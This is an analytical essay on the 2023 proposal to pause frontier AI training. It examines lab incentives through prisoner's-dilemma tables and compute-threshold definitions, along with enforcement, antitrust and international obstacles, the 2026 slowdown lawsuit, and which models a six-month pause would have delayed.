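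The leaders have since become more willing to discuss slowing down. Notebookcheck reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark signed the statement on pacing in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports his proposal that the leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown if a US standards body found major risks.

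### Why no laboratory wanted to pause alone

The leaders who refused to join still thought AI carried risks. Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) teased Altman for asking for more nuance and then signing a text of only 22 words. This was a little unfair, because a text without demands needs less detail. Hassabis would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits, but he signed because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk.

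A company can believe that training larger AI models is dangerous and still refuse to pause. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause or train a larger model. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better for the laboratory concerned.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A trains | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

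Suppose two laboratories, A and B, both prefer a joint pause to a race, since a race leaves them less time to make their models safe. A still does better by training, whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, A gets 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by pausing. B is in the same position, so both train and each gets 1, when a joint pause would have given each 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

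A company that is more afraid of the technology might see less advantage in winning the race, because a dangerous model could also harm the company itself. Suppose that for company A, training while company B pauses is worth only 2, while both pausing is worth 3, both training is worth 1, and pausing alone is worth 0. A would now rather pause if it knew that B would too, so its decision depends on whether it trusts B. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and training is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better for A only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause.

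This is why FLI wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be "public and verifiable". If they all joined, no company would fall behind by pausing alone. Verification would reduce the reward for cheating, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that discovered the cheating could start training again. Suppose A cheats from the first day and B finds out after a fraction *f* of the pause. A gets 4 until then and 1 for the rest, an average of 1 + 3*f*. That is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its word if *f* is below two thirds, so B would have to discover the cheating within the first four months of a six-month pause to deter it. A laboratory that waited until near the end to cheat would be harder to deter.

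The Future of Life Institute could collect signatures, but it had no right to inspect data centres and no way to punish a company that broke a promise to pause. Signatures from thousands of professors gave Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, little reason to expect that OpenAI would stop.

The companies could have provided some of the assurance themselves. *Request to AGI organizations* suggested that public statements from the laboratories would make coordination more likely. For example, Google could have said it would pause if OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they could have made the same promise. One reader proposed that the companies share drafts privately and publish them simultaneously, so that none had to go first. Zvi thought at most four laboratories could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the next six months, so a few promises might have been enough. Pichai came close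 to making such a promise, but he never said Google would stop if the others did.

Such promises would still not bind anyone who refused to join. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China", and wanted everyone to meet quickly to discuss guardrails instead, according to Fortune (2023). The table shows why he might worry, since a third laboratory that kept training would gain while A and B paused. But how much it gained would depend on how far behind it started, and FLI had argued that nobody could catch up in six months.

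### The critics who saw no need to stop

Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, thought the pause was a bad idea even if everyone complied. In an online discussion in April 2023, they argued that it would delay useful work for little gain in safety. Ng pointed to new uses of AI in education and healthcare that better models would improve. He accepted that AI caused real problems, such as bias, but thought its benefits were much larger. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products that reached the public but not research, because people would learn to make AI safer through research. He also thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, since nobody had a design for it.

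The lost benefits were real but limited, because GPT-4 would have stayed on the market and a pause would have delayed the benefits of the next models by some months. LeCun's distinction between products and research is more important. It works well for most of the harms that the ethics researchers described, and Marcus took a similar position when he told the Senate that he would rather pause deployment than training. But some models could be dangerous before anyone sells them, and the distinction works less well for those. Amodei wanted tests during training for this reason, as well as better security, because a thief could steal a model that its developer had decided not to release.

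Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he did not think "asking one particular group to pause" would solve the challenges. He wondered who was supposed to stop and whether every country would agree. His comment about "one particular group" was not quite fair to FLI's letter, which had asked all the key developers to stop. But he was right that the pause would bind only those who agreed to it, and none of the leading companies did.

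Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who sat on Microsoft's board and had recently left OpenAI's, called the letter virtue signalling, meaning a public display of good values that achieves nothing. Some signers had made this criticism easier by admitting that they did not expect a pause. But Tallinn wanted a public list of names because it could be a useful signal even if no company stopped.

### Whether some signers wanted time to catch up

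Gates and Hoffman had ties to OpenAI, the company a pause would have affected most. People were also suspicious of signers who competed with OpenAI, above all Elon Musk. Mathews (2023) pointed out in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* that Musk had been OpenAI's biggest initial donor. A limit at GPT-4's level would have held OpenAI back first.

Musk's later actions made the suspicion much stronger. He had registered a new company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. In April he told Fox News that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He announced the company as xAI in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. According to xAI, the first Grok model was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have trained it without breaking the pause he had called for.

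Musk may still have wanted a pause. In the two-laboratory example, even a company that would prefer everyone to stop has good reason to train if it expects its rival to carry on. Amodei defended Anthropic's work partly on similar grounds, warning against leaving the technology to America's adversaries. Musk's behaviour therefore fits both explanations. But he had set up an AI company before the letter came out, and FLI's list described him only as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, so readers could not take his new interest into account.

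Most of the other signers had no AI company to protect, so Musk's motives are weak evidence of theirs. OpenAI's closest competitors, Google and Anthropic, did not support the letter, even though neither had released anything as capable as GPT-4 and a pause would have given them six months to match it. If the letter had mainly been a way to catch up with OpenAI, one would expect both companies to have welcomed it.

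## Whether governments or companies could have enforced a pause

In the letter, FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium, a pause binding on companies whether or not they agreed, if the companies did not stop quickly. After the leading companies declined to join, only governments could have brought about the pause, and none tried. Policy researchers gave practical reasons why a moratorium would fail. Governments would have to define what it forbids, catch companies that break it and have the legal power to stop them. A pause agreed among companies needs no such power, but it may break competition law. Either kind of pause loses much of its value if other countries carry on.

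### How officials responded

On 30 March 2023, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signers wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she said the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. She had nothing to announce. When Fox News asked for more, she referred it to the National Security Council, which had not commented a day later, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Two senators commented, but neither proposed stopping any AI work. Mike Rounds wanted AI to meet the same ethical and privacy standards as other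 activities, and Gary Peters planned a series of hearings.

The administration became more active, but it asked companies to build AI responsibly rather than to stop building it. Boak (2023) reported in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* that Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies on 4 May, while the White House launched initiatives on rights and safety.

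The warmest official reply came from twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei. In their own open letter that April, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they shared some of FLI's concerns and agreed with its "core message", but rejected its "more alarmist statements". They described the core message as a need for "significant political attention", which leaves out the pause. They promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. They also asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit, and urged companies to keep control of what they were building.

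Tegmark was delighted with the reply and did not mind the charge of alarmism. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Making regulation a mainstream subject, which he called a key aim of the letter, was easier to achieve than a moratorium.

### The complaint against OpenAI

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter, filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 30 March. CAIDP had announced its plan ten days earlier, as Fortune (2023) noted, so the complaint was not a response to the letter, though the timing made it look like one. In the announcement, published on 20 March, Rotenberg and his colleague Merve Hickok said they would ask the FTC to "hit the pause button" (CAIDP, 2023).

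CAIDP's complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The complaint cited OpenAI's own documents, in which the company had acknowledged that GPT-4 could reinforce demeaning stereotypes and help with disinformation before releasing it commercially. It also cited OpenAI's price list to show that GPT-4 was a product and therefore under the FTC's authority.

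CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT models, require an independent assessment before any future release, set up a public system for reporting incidents and begin writing rules for the whole generative AI industry. Even if the FTC had agreed to all of this, OpenAI could probably have kept training a larger model, though it could not have sold the model without an assessment. CAIDP's request was closer to what Gary Marcus told the Senate he wanted than to what FLI's letter requested.

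The FTC did open an investigation, which newspapers reported in July. In mid-November, more than seven months after its complaint, CAIDP was still asking for an order against OpenAI. Even with a relevant law, a named company and a product on sale, the agency had not issued one within the six months FLI had proposed for the pause.

### Cowen's political objections

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thought the letter's supporters had forgotten about politics. In *The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he asked whether regulation worked so well even in areas simpler than AI, and how well the signers expected Congress to handle the next crisis over the national debt. He saw no sign in the letter of public choice economics, which studies how politicians and officials respond to their own incentives, and he cited an old Washington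 saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He also doubted that companies could stop making progress while they continued to improve safety testing, since the two kinds of work overlap.

A few days later, Cowen (2023) added in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that merely announcing a voluntary pause would cause trouble for companies by attracting regulators, legislators and perhaps investigations. He asked what proof a company would need before it could resume training. If nobody had settled that in advance, politicians could extend the delay indefinitely.

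Zvi replied that FLI's first step was for the few companies able to train a model beyond GPT-4 to agree not to, which didn't involve Congress, so it was unfair to judge the pause as a government programme. He also thought Cowen wanted too much detail from a two-page letter, and compared this to refusing to call for a ceasefire and a peace conference until everyone had agreed on the terms of the future trade deal.

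The comparison to a ceasefire is partly apt, but people who call for a ceasefire usually know what would count as peace. FLI wanted AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew how to show that. FLI asked companies to pause first and governments to step in if they refused. The companies did refuse, so Cowen's questions about Congress were fair.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering, law and public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, criticized the idea of a government moratorium in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which Brookings published on 11 April 2023. He expected that, as the end of the six months approached, some people would demand an extension, others would demand that the moratorium end and still others would propose different rules. Meanwhile, companies would not know whom to hire or what to build.

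### Defining "more powerful than GPT-4"

Villasenor asked what the size limit would be, what officials would measure and who would measure it. FLI had suggested training compute as the measure, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used for GPT-4, so a rule against exceeding that amount seems unworkable.

The secrecy was less of an obstacle than it seems, because developers can calculate the compute of a training run before they start. It is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, if 25,000 chips each average 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is 25,000 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, but Epoch's researchers later estimated a similar total for GPT-4. A regulator could have picked a round number near that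 total without learning OpenAI's exact figure.

Governments soon set numerical thresholds for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about twice the compute of the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. If FLI had used the American threshold, OpenAI could have trained a model with about five times as much compute as GPT-4 without breaking the pause.

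Legislators can write a compute limit into law, but FLI's limit would have been harder to enforce than the existing ones. A developer that exceeds the European limit has to notify the European Commission, test its model and manage the risks. If that limit is slightly too low or too high, some company does unnecessary paperwork or avoids paperwork it should have done. A moratorium with the same limit would have stopped a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so companies would have had far more reason to dispute the limit or design around it.

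Villasenor also worried about methods that produce powerful AI with less training. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, as Amodei estimated, six months of progress would have made training about 1.4 times as efficient, a tolerable gain under a fixed limit. After three years, training would have been eight times as efficient, and the limit would have done little to restrain developers. The European Commission can revise its threshold and designate models that fall below it. Officials could therefore have defined a workable limit for a six-month pause. For a longer one, they would have had to keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed, and defend each change.

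### Detecting a forbidden training run

According to the Brookings post, the American government had neither the staff nor the technical means to check that companies were complying. It would have had to ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and it had no easy way to list them. Villasenor thought cheating would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower. He contrasted nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are hard to obtain and have few other uses, with AI, which needs only data and computing power that are easy to obtain and have countless lawful uses.

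This is right about AI in general but wrong about the small part of it that FLI wanted to pause. FLI and Zvi had both proposed limiting training because a large run ties up so much specialised equipment for so long. In 2023 inspectors would have had only a handful of companies to watch. Many of their employees had friends at rival firms, and some employees had signed the letter, so a whistleblower was a realistic prospect.

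Villasenor's last point, about lawful uses, is much harder to answer. An inspector who finds a large cluster of chips cannot tell from the hardware alone whether its owner is training a frontier model, running an existing chatbot for millions of customers, or carrying out many small experiments. FLI would have allowed the last two. To tell the difference, the inspector needs access to the company's records or a device that reports what the chips are doing. FLI proposed such monitoring in its April paper, but no government had a tested system ready to install.

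The compute thresholds have not solved this. As Villasenor predicted, the European law relies on developers to report their own training runs, and the revoked American order did too. The American order also required companies to declare very large clusters, so officials would have known where to look but not what the clusters were being used for. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its policy institute would do research to "help build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require", which suggests that those systems did not yet exist.

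Cheating matters less if it is discovered within the first four months, the deadline in the example of the two laboratories. A large training run takes about that long, so monitors had a reasonable chance of noticing in time one that started on the first day.

### The power to stop it

In the Brookings post, Villasenor argued that no federal or state body in the United States had clear authority to order a moratorium on training. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and he found it ironic that an agency responsible for competition might tell rivals to stop and restart at the same time. Congress could pass a law under its constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce, but that power has limits. Villasenor also thought companies had a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment, which protects receiving information as well as speaking, gave them a right to train models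 on lawfully obtained data. Any moratorium would have faced an immediate court challenge.

Congress could in principle give regulators power over AI, as it has over drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and supporters of a pause could argue that the lack of authority is a reason to do so. But the letter called for governments to act if the companies did not pause "quickly", and Congress was still planning hearings. Even a law passed at record speed might have spent much of the six months in court.

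Others did not want the new power at all. In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole preferred to use existing law, such as civil rights and consumer protection rules and the power to recall defective products, and wanted officials to develop new tools as actual problems arose. CAIDP tried to use existing law in this way with its complaint. The complaint's slow progress suggests that the three were too confident in existing law, and most of the laws they listed apply to products in use, not to a model still in training.

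Governments have since gained some authority over frontier models, mostly to obtain information about them and regulate their release. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to demand reports from developers. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the market. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group. None of these measures expressly lets an official halt a training run because the model would be too powerful. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology, and announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models.

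### Whether companies could legally agree to pause

A voluntary agreement among companies to pause would not depend on the government's power to stop them, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The pause FLI wanted was an agreement among the main competitors in an industry not to improve their products for six months.

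Companies that agreed to pause because racing was dangerous could not have safely relied on that motive as a defence under the Sherman Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider a similar argument from an association of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

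Critics in 2023 said far more about China and Congress than about antitrust law. The problem became urgent in September 2026, when the companies' leaders began to talk about slowing down. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation across the industry. He suggested that the US government mediate, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk responded favourably in public the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working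 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who paid for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers got less for their money as a result. They want triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide and a court order ending the alleged agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

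Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. They trace the agreement's beginnings to the July 2026 statement on pacing that employees of several laboratories had signed.

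The lawsuit's allegations do not establish what the law forbids. Several executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and companies can work together on safety tests without fixing the speed of their research. Even so, Cowen's warning that merely announcing a pause would bring legal trouble looks more plausible than it did in 2023, because these companies had not announced a pause and the suit still came six days after the essay. The suit also casts doubt on a 2023 proposal that each laboratory publicly promise to pause if the others did, since such promises would have looked even more like an offer and an acceptance.

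Amodei has found little support for a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, who had asked the Senate witnesses about a moratorium in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", though they too wanted a way to hold safety talks. An American waiver would not have been enough, because the companies also operate in Europe, and Constantin pointed out that they have nobody to ask for a waiver there.

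Most antitrust experts think the companies can cooperate on safety to a considerable extent without an exemption. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them in November, the most common answer was that courts could already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion, but that official guidance would help. Several of the replies, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), mention business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. The lawyer Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implied. One expert on the panel warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and thought regulators should not weigh lost competition against safety.

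A joint halt to training carried more antitrust risk than shared tests and safety standards, because it is much closer to the kind of agreement that courts distrust. The companies could have asked for a business review letter in 2023, and a favourable answer would have removed much of the risk, but none of them is known to have tried. A government moratorium, the other route FLI proposed, would have avoided the problem because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other, but a government could not have acted as quickly as the companies.

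### Other countries' incentive to defect

Villasenor observed that a moratorium in the United States would have had no force abroad, and that foreign companies would have gained knowledge and jobs while American ones waited. Cowen thought FLI had ignored America's responsibility to stay ahead of hostile powers. Orrell and his co-authors cited the Soviet Union, which joined a treaty against biological weapons during the Cold War, ignored it and raced ahead with their development.

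The Internet Governance Project gives the most complete version of this argument, in a passage it first published in an academic journal and repeated in 2026. An effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to take part. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust one another enough to stop, and none would want foreigners inspecting its most advanced hardware and software. Each would gain a military or commercial advantage by carrying on while the others paused. Even if inspectors could detect every breach, nobody could force a large and powerful country to comply. A global pause that worked would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide, which the group would regard as a harm in itself.

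In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that nobody "wins" by developing powerful systems that they may be unable to control, so a country that defected from a pause would endanger itself too. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see other countries' pause as an opportunity. FLI also argued that nobody could catch up in six months, which applies only to a short pause.

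One supporter of a moratorium proposed that every country immediately pass a law that would take effect only in 2025. The laws would then ban any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. No country would have to stop before the others, and all would have a deadline for setting up the regulator. The scheme depends on countries trusting each other not to repeal their laws as the date approaches, so it mostly postpones the problem of defection.

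The Soviet example is weaker evidence than Orrell and his co-authors suggest. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet Union could cheat with little fear of discovery. The superpowers also signed nuclear arms treaties that they could check by satellite and later by on-site inspection, and those held up better, although nobody could enforce them. Each side kept to the limits largely because breaking them would have left the other free to start building again. A country can therefore have reason to honour an agreement that no one can enforce, provided that its rivals would notice a breach in time to respond. The Internet Governance Project is too quick to treat the lack of a world police force as decisive.

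Governments cannot yet verify an AI agreement the way they could count missiles. Missile silos have a single purpose and are visible in satellite photographs, whereas data centres have many uses. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites one expert who thought in September 2026 that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties. The Internet Governance Project doubts that better technology would be enough. Its members had earlier tried to help set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what such a body should do but rival states would not commit to it. Researchers may well work out how to verify a pause in AI training before any two governments agree to let them test the method.

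## What a six-month pause in 2023 would have changed

If the leading companies had observed the pause, it would have lasted from late March to late September 2023. Critics expected that OpenAI would lose its lead, China would catch up, or AI would leap forward when the pause ended, while supporters hoped for progress on safety. Both sides were guessing at the time about what the companies were training. Later estimates suggest that only one project under way in those months, at Google, was clearly larger than GPT-4.

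### The models in training

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. The notes in its database, *Compute-intensive models*, give a 90% confidence interval of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, so the limit FLI wanted is uncertain by a factor of about five. The table compares GPT-4 with the main models that companies announced over the following year and that might have been in training during the pause.

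| Model | Company | Announced | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | November 2023 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

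On 10 May 2023, Google (2023) announced that Gemini was "still in training" and would come out in several sizes after safety testing. The announcement covered the whole Gemini family, so it does not prove that Ultra, the largest version, was already being trained. The Gemini Team later reported training Ultra on a large fleet of Google's own chips across several data centres, a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2. Epoch's estimate of Ultra's training compute relies on benchmark scores and guesses about the hardware. In August 2023, the industry analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) gave a higher figure in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, predicting that Google would exceed GPT-4's compute fivefold by the end of the year. They added that Gemini's successor was already in training.

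Ultra was therefore very probably larger than GPT-4, and Google probably did much of the training during the months of FLI's proposed pause. The exact dates are unknown, but the web page *Google DeepMind Gemini* gives May to November as a guess.

Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 during the rest of the proposed pause. In June he said OpenAI was "nowhere close" to starting and still needed new ideas, according to The Decoder. Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's chip sales in February that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, but OpenAI did not release a model of that name until August 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4.

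Altman's denials covered only GPT-5, not other large models OpenAI might train. GPT-4 Turbo could fall on either side of the limit, because Epoch estimated its compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same uncertainty applies to Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic trained that model on data up to August 2023, so most of the training probably took place when the pause would have been ending or later. Epoch's list also leaves out any large training run that a company abandoned or kept secret.

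On this evidence, a pause would have held Google back and might have slightly affected OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2023, OpenAI had seemed the company a limit would hold back first, because FLI's published figures put it so far ahead. A pause would have delayed Google's answer to GPT-4, which gave Google a commercial reason to refuse that neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned. Google's refusal is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the letter would not have helped OpenAI's rivals.

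The result also depends on the compute limit. If FLI had set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold President Biden adopted that October, the pause would not have stopped any model on Epoch's list. The first model above that level was Grok 3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

### What the companies could have continued

OpenAI could have carried out nearly all of its known plans during the pause, because Altman wanted to improve its models in ways other than making them larger. The company had just announced plug-ins that let GPT-4 run the code it wrote and take actions on a user's behalf, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). The plug-ins changed what people could do with the model without a new training run above the limit.

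Google could still have launched PaLM 2, which it built into more than 25 products in May, and could probably have trained the smaller versions of Gemini. All the companies could have kept collecting data, buying chips, building data centres and running small experiments. Some safety researchers feared that the companies would also put more effort into finding better methods.

The main direct effect would have been a delay to Gemini Ultra, which reached the public in February 2024. If Google had started training six months later, the release might have slipped to August. The delay could have been shorter if Google had read the limit as a cap on compute. If the guess that Ultra was trained from May to November is right and the work went at a steady pace, it passed GPT-4's total training compute some time in July. Google could have trained until then, saved the model and resumed in late September.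 FLI would presumably have objected, but it did not specify in its letter what should happen to a run that had not yet reached the limit.

### How large the overhang would have been

The size of an overhang depends on how much growth in training compute companies miss during the pause. If frontier training compute normally grows by a factor of *g* each year and the pause lasts *t* years, the missed growth is a factor of *gᵗ*.

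At a growth rate of fourfold a year, growth over six months is a factor of two (the square root of four), and growth over five years is a factor of 1,024 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth since 2020 a little higher, at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Length of pause | Missed growth at 4× a year | Missed growth at 5× a year |
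|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5 |
| 3 years | 64 | 125 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 3,125 |

For comparison, GPT-4 took about seventy times as much compute as GPT-3, by FLI's published estimate. That step took the models from often losing track of the topic to passing a simulated bar exam. At either growth rate, a pause would have to last roughly three years to build up an overhang that large. A factor of two is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to Gemini Ultra, which Google took without any pause.

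The calculation assumes that companies recover all the missed growth at once. That is close to realistic for a six-month pause, because they would already have ordered the chips and started the buildings. It is much less certain for a five-year pause. Epoch attributes the growth in compute to more chips, longer training runs and better chips, and companies forbidden to train larger models would have less reason to buy so many chips. They would also need time to catch up, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

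The period after GPT-4, when no pause was in force, offers some evidence of these limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that growth in the largest training runs stalled, partly because companies had run out of GPUs and needed time to build data centres. They had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Even companies that were free to train a model a thousand times larger could not have done so immediately.

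The calculation, however, leaves out better algorithms. If their efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei estimated, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six months and 32 in five years. Including this growth raises the overhang from 2 to 2.8 after a six-month pause. After a five-year pause, it rises from about a thousand to more than 30,000, though research would probably slow down if nobody could test ideas at full scale.

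Even if AI development caught up completely after a pause, it would only reach the point where it would have been without one. The danger is in getting there in one step, because people lose the chance to learn from the models in between. Hassabis worried about this over ten years, and the researcher Nora Belrose later made it part of a broader case against pausing. It is a serious objection to a long pause that ends suddenly, but it has little force against a six-month one. Zvi also dismissed it for six months, though he thought the concern was real for much longer pauses.

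This objection is in tension with the complaint that a pause would set progress back by years. The faster companies recover the missed growth, the larger the jump and the shorter the lasting delay.

### OpenAI's lead

A LessWrong user opposed the pause because it would use up six months of OpenAI's lead and leave several companies about level. The user thought OpenAI's clear lead was arguably the safest arrangement, because a company that is well ahead can slow down later, when the risks are greater, and competitors who see little hope of catching up have less reason to rush. The user also preferred OpenAI in front because it at least took existential risk seriously, unlike Meta or the Chinese company Baidu. Matthew Barnett had a similar worry about narrowing the lead.

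Zvi doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that would matter in the long run, and he thought a six-month pause would hardly reduce its lead. He argued that the lead "wasn't worth much" if six months were enough to destroy it.

That last remark is too hasty, because six months may be what a careful company needs to test a dangerous model. OpenAI took about that long to test GPT-4. But the argument about the lead still fails, because OpenAI says it did not train GPT-5 in the six months in question, so a pause would have changed little for it. Anthropic and Inflection could have kept working towards GPT-4's level, as they did. Google, the rival with the most computing power, would have had to wait.

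Gemini Ultra reached the public about eleven months after GPT-4. A pause that delayed Google but barely affected OpenAI's plans would, if anything, have lengthened OpenAI's lead. Nobody outside the companies could have been sure of this in March 2023. An early version of the letter said that GPT-5 was in training, and anyone who believed that had good reason to think a pause would hurt OpenAI most.

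It is harder to guess how a pause would have affected the race afterwards, and we can't work it out from the training records. Google might have cut Ultra's safety testing short to make up for lost time, or it might equally have gained some trust in its rivals, as Tallinn and Zvi hoped.

### Whether China would have caught up

The Future of Life Institute answered fears about China by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that answer holds up well for 2023. The first Chinese model above 10²⁵ FLOP on Epoch's list is GLM-4, which Zhipu AI released in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4. Epoch estimates that it took a little over half as much compute as GPT-4. A Chinese laboratory that ignored the pause would therefore probably have stayed below the limit for the whole six months. One LessWrong user thought the Chinese government might welcome a delay, since it would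 need time to work out how to censor chatbots.

Measured by capabilities instead of compute, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to Epoch. If American companies had made no progress for six months while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, an average gap would have shrunk to one month, and the smallest would have become a two-month Chinese lead. This calculation somewhat overstates the danger, because American companies would have kept improving their existing models, and followers often copy the leader's methods, which is harder when the leader stops producing new ones.

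Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 differ. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The same month, Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. CAISI's estimate is in months and Stanford's is based on scores, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

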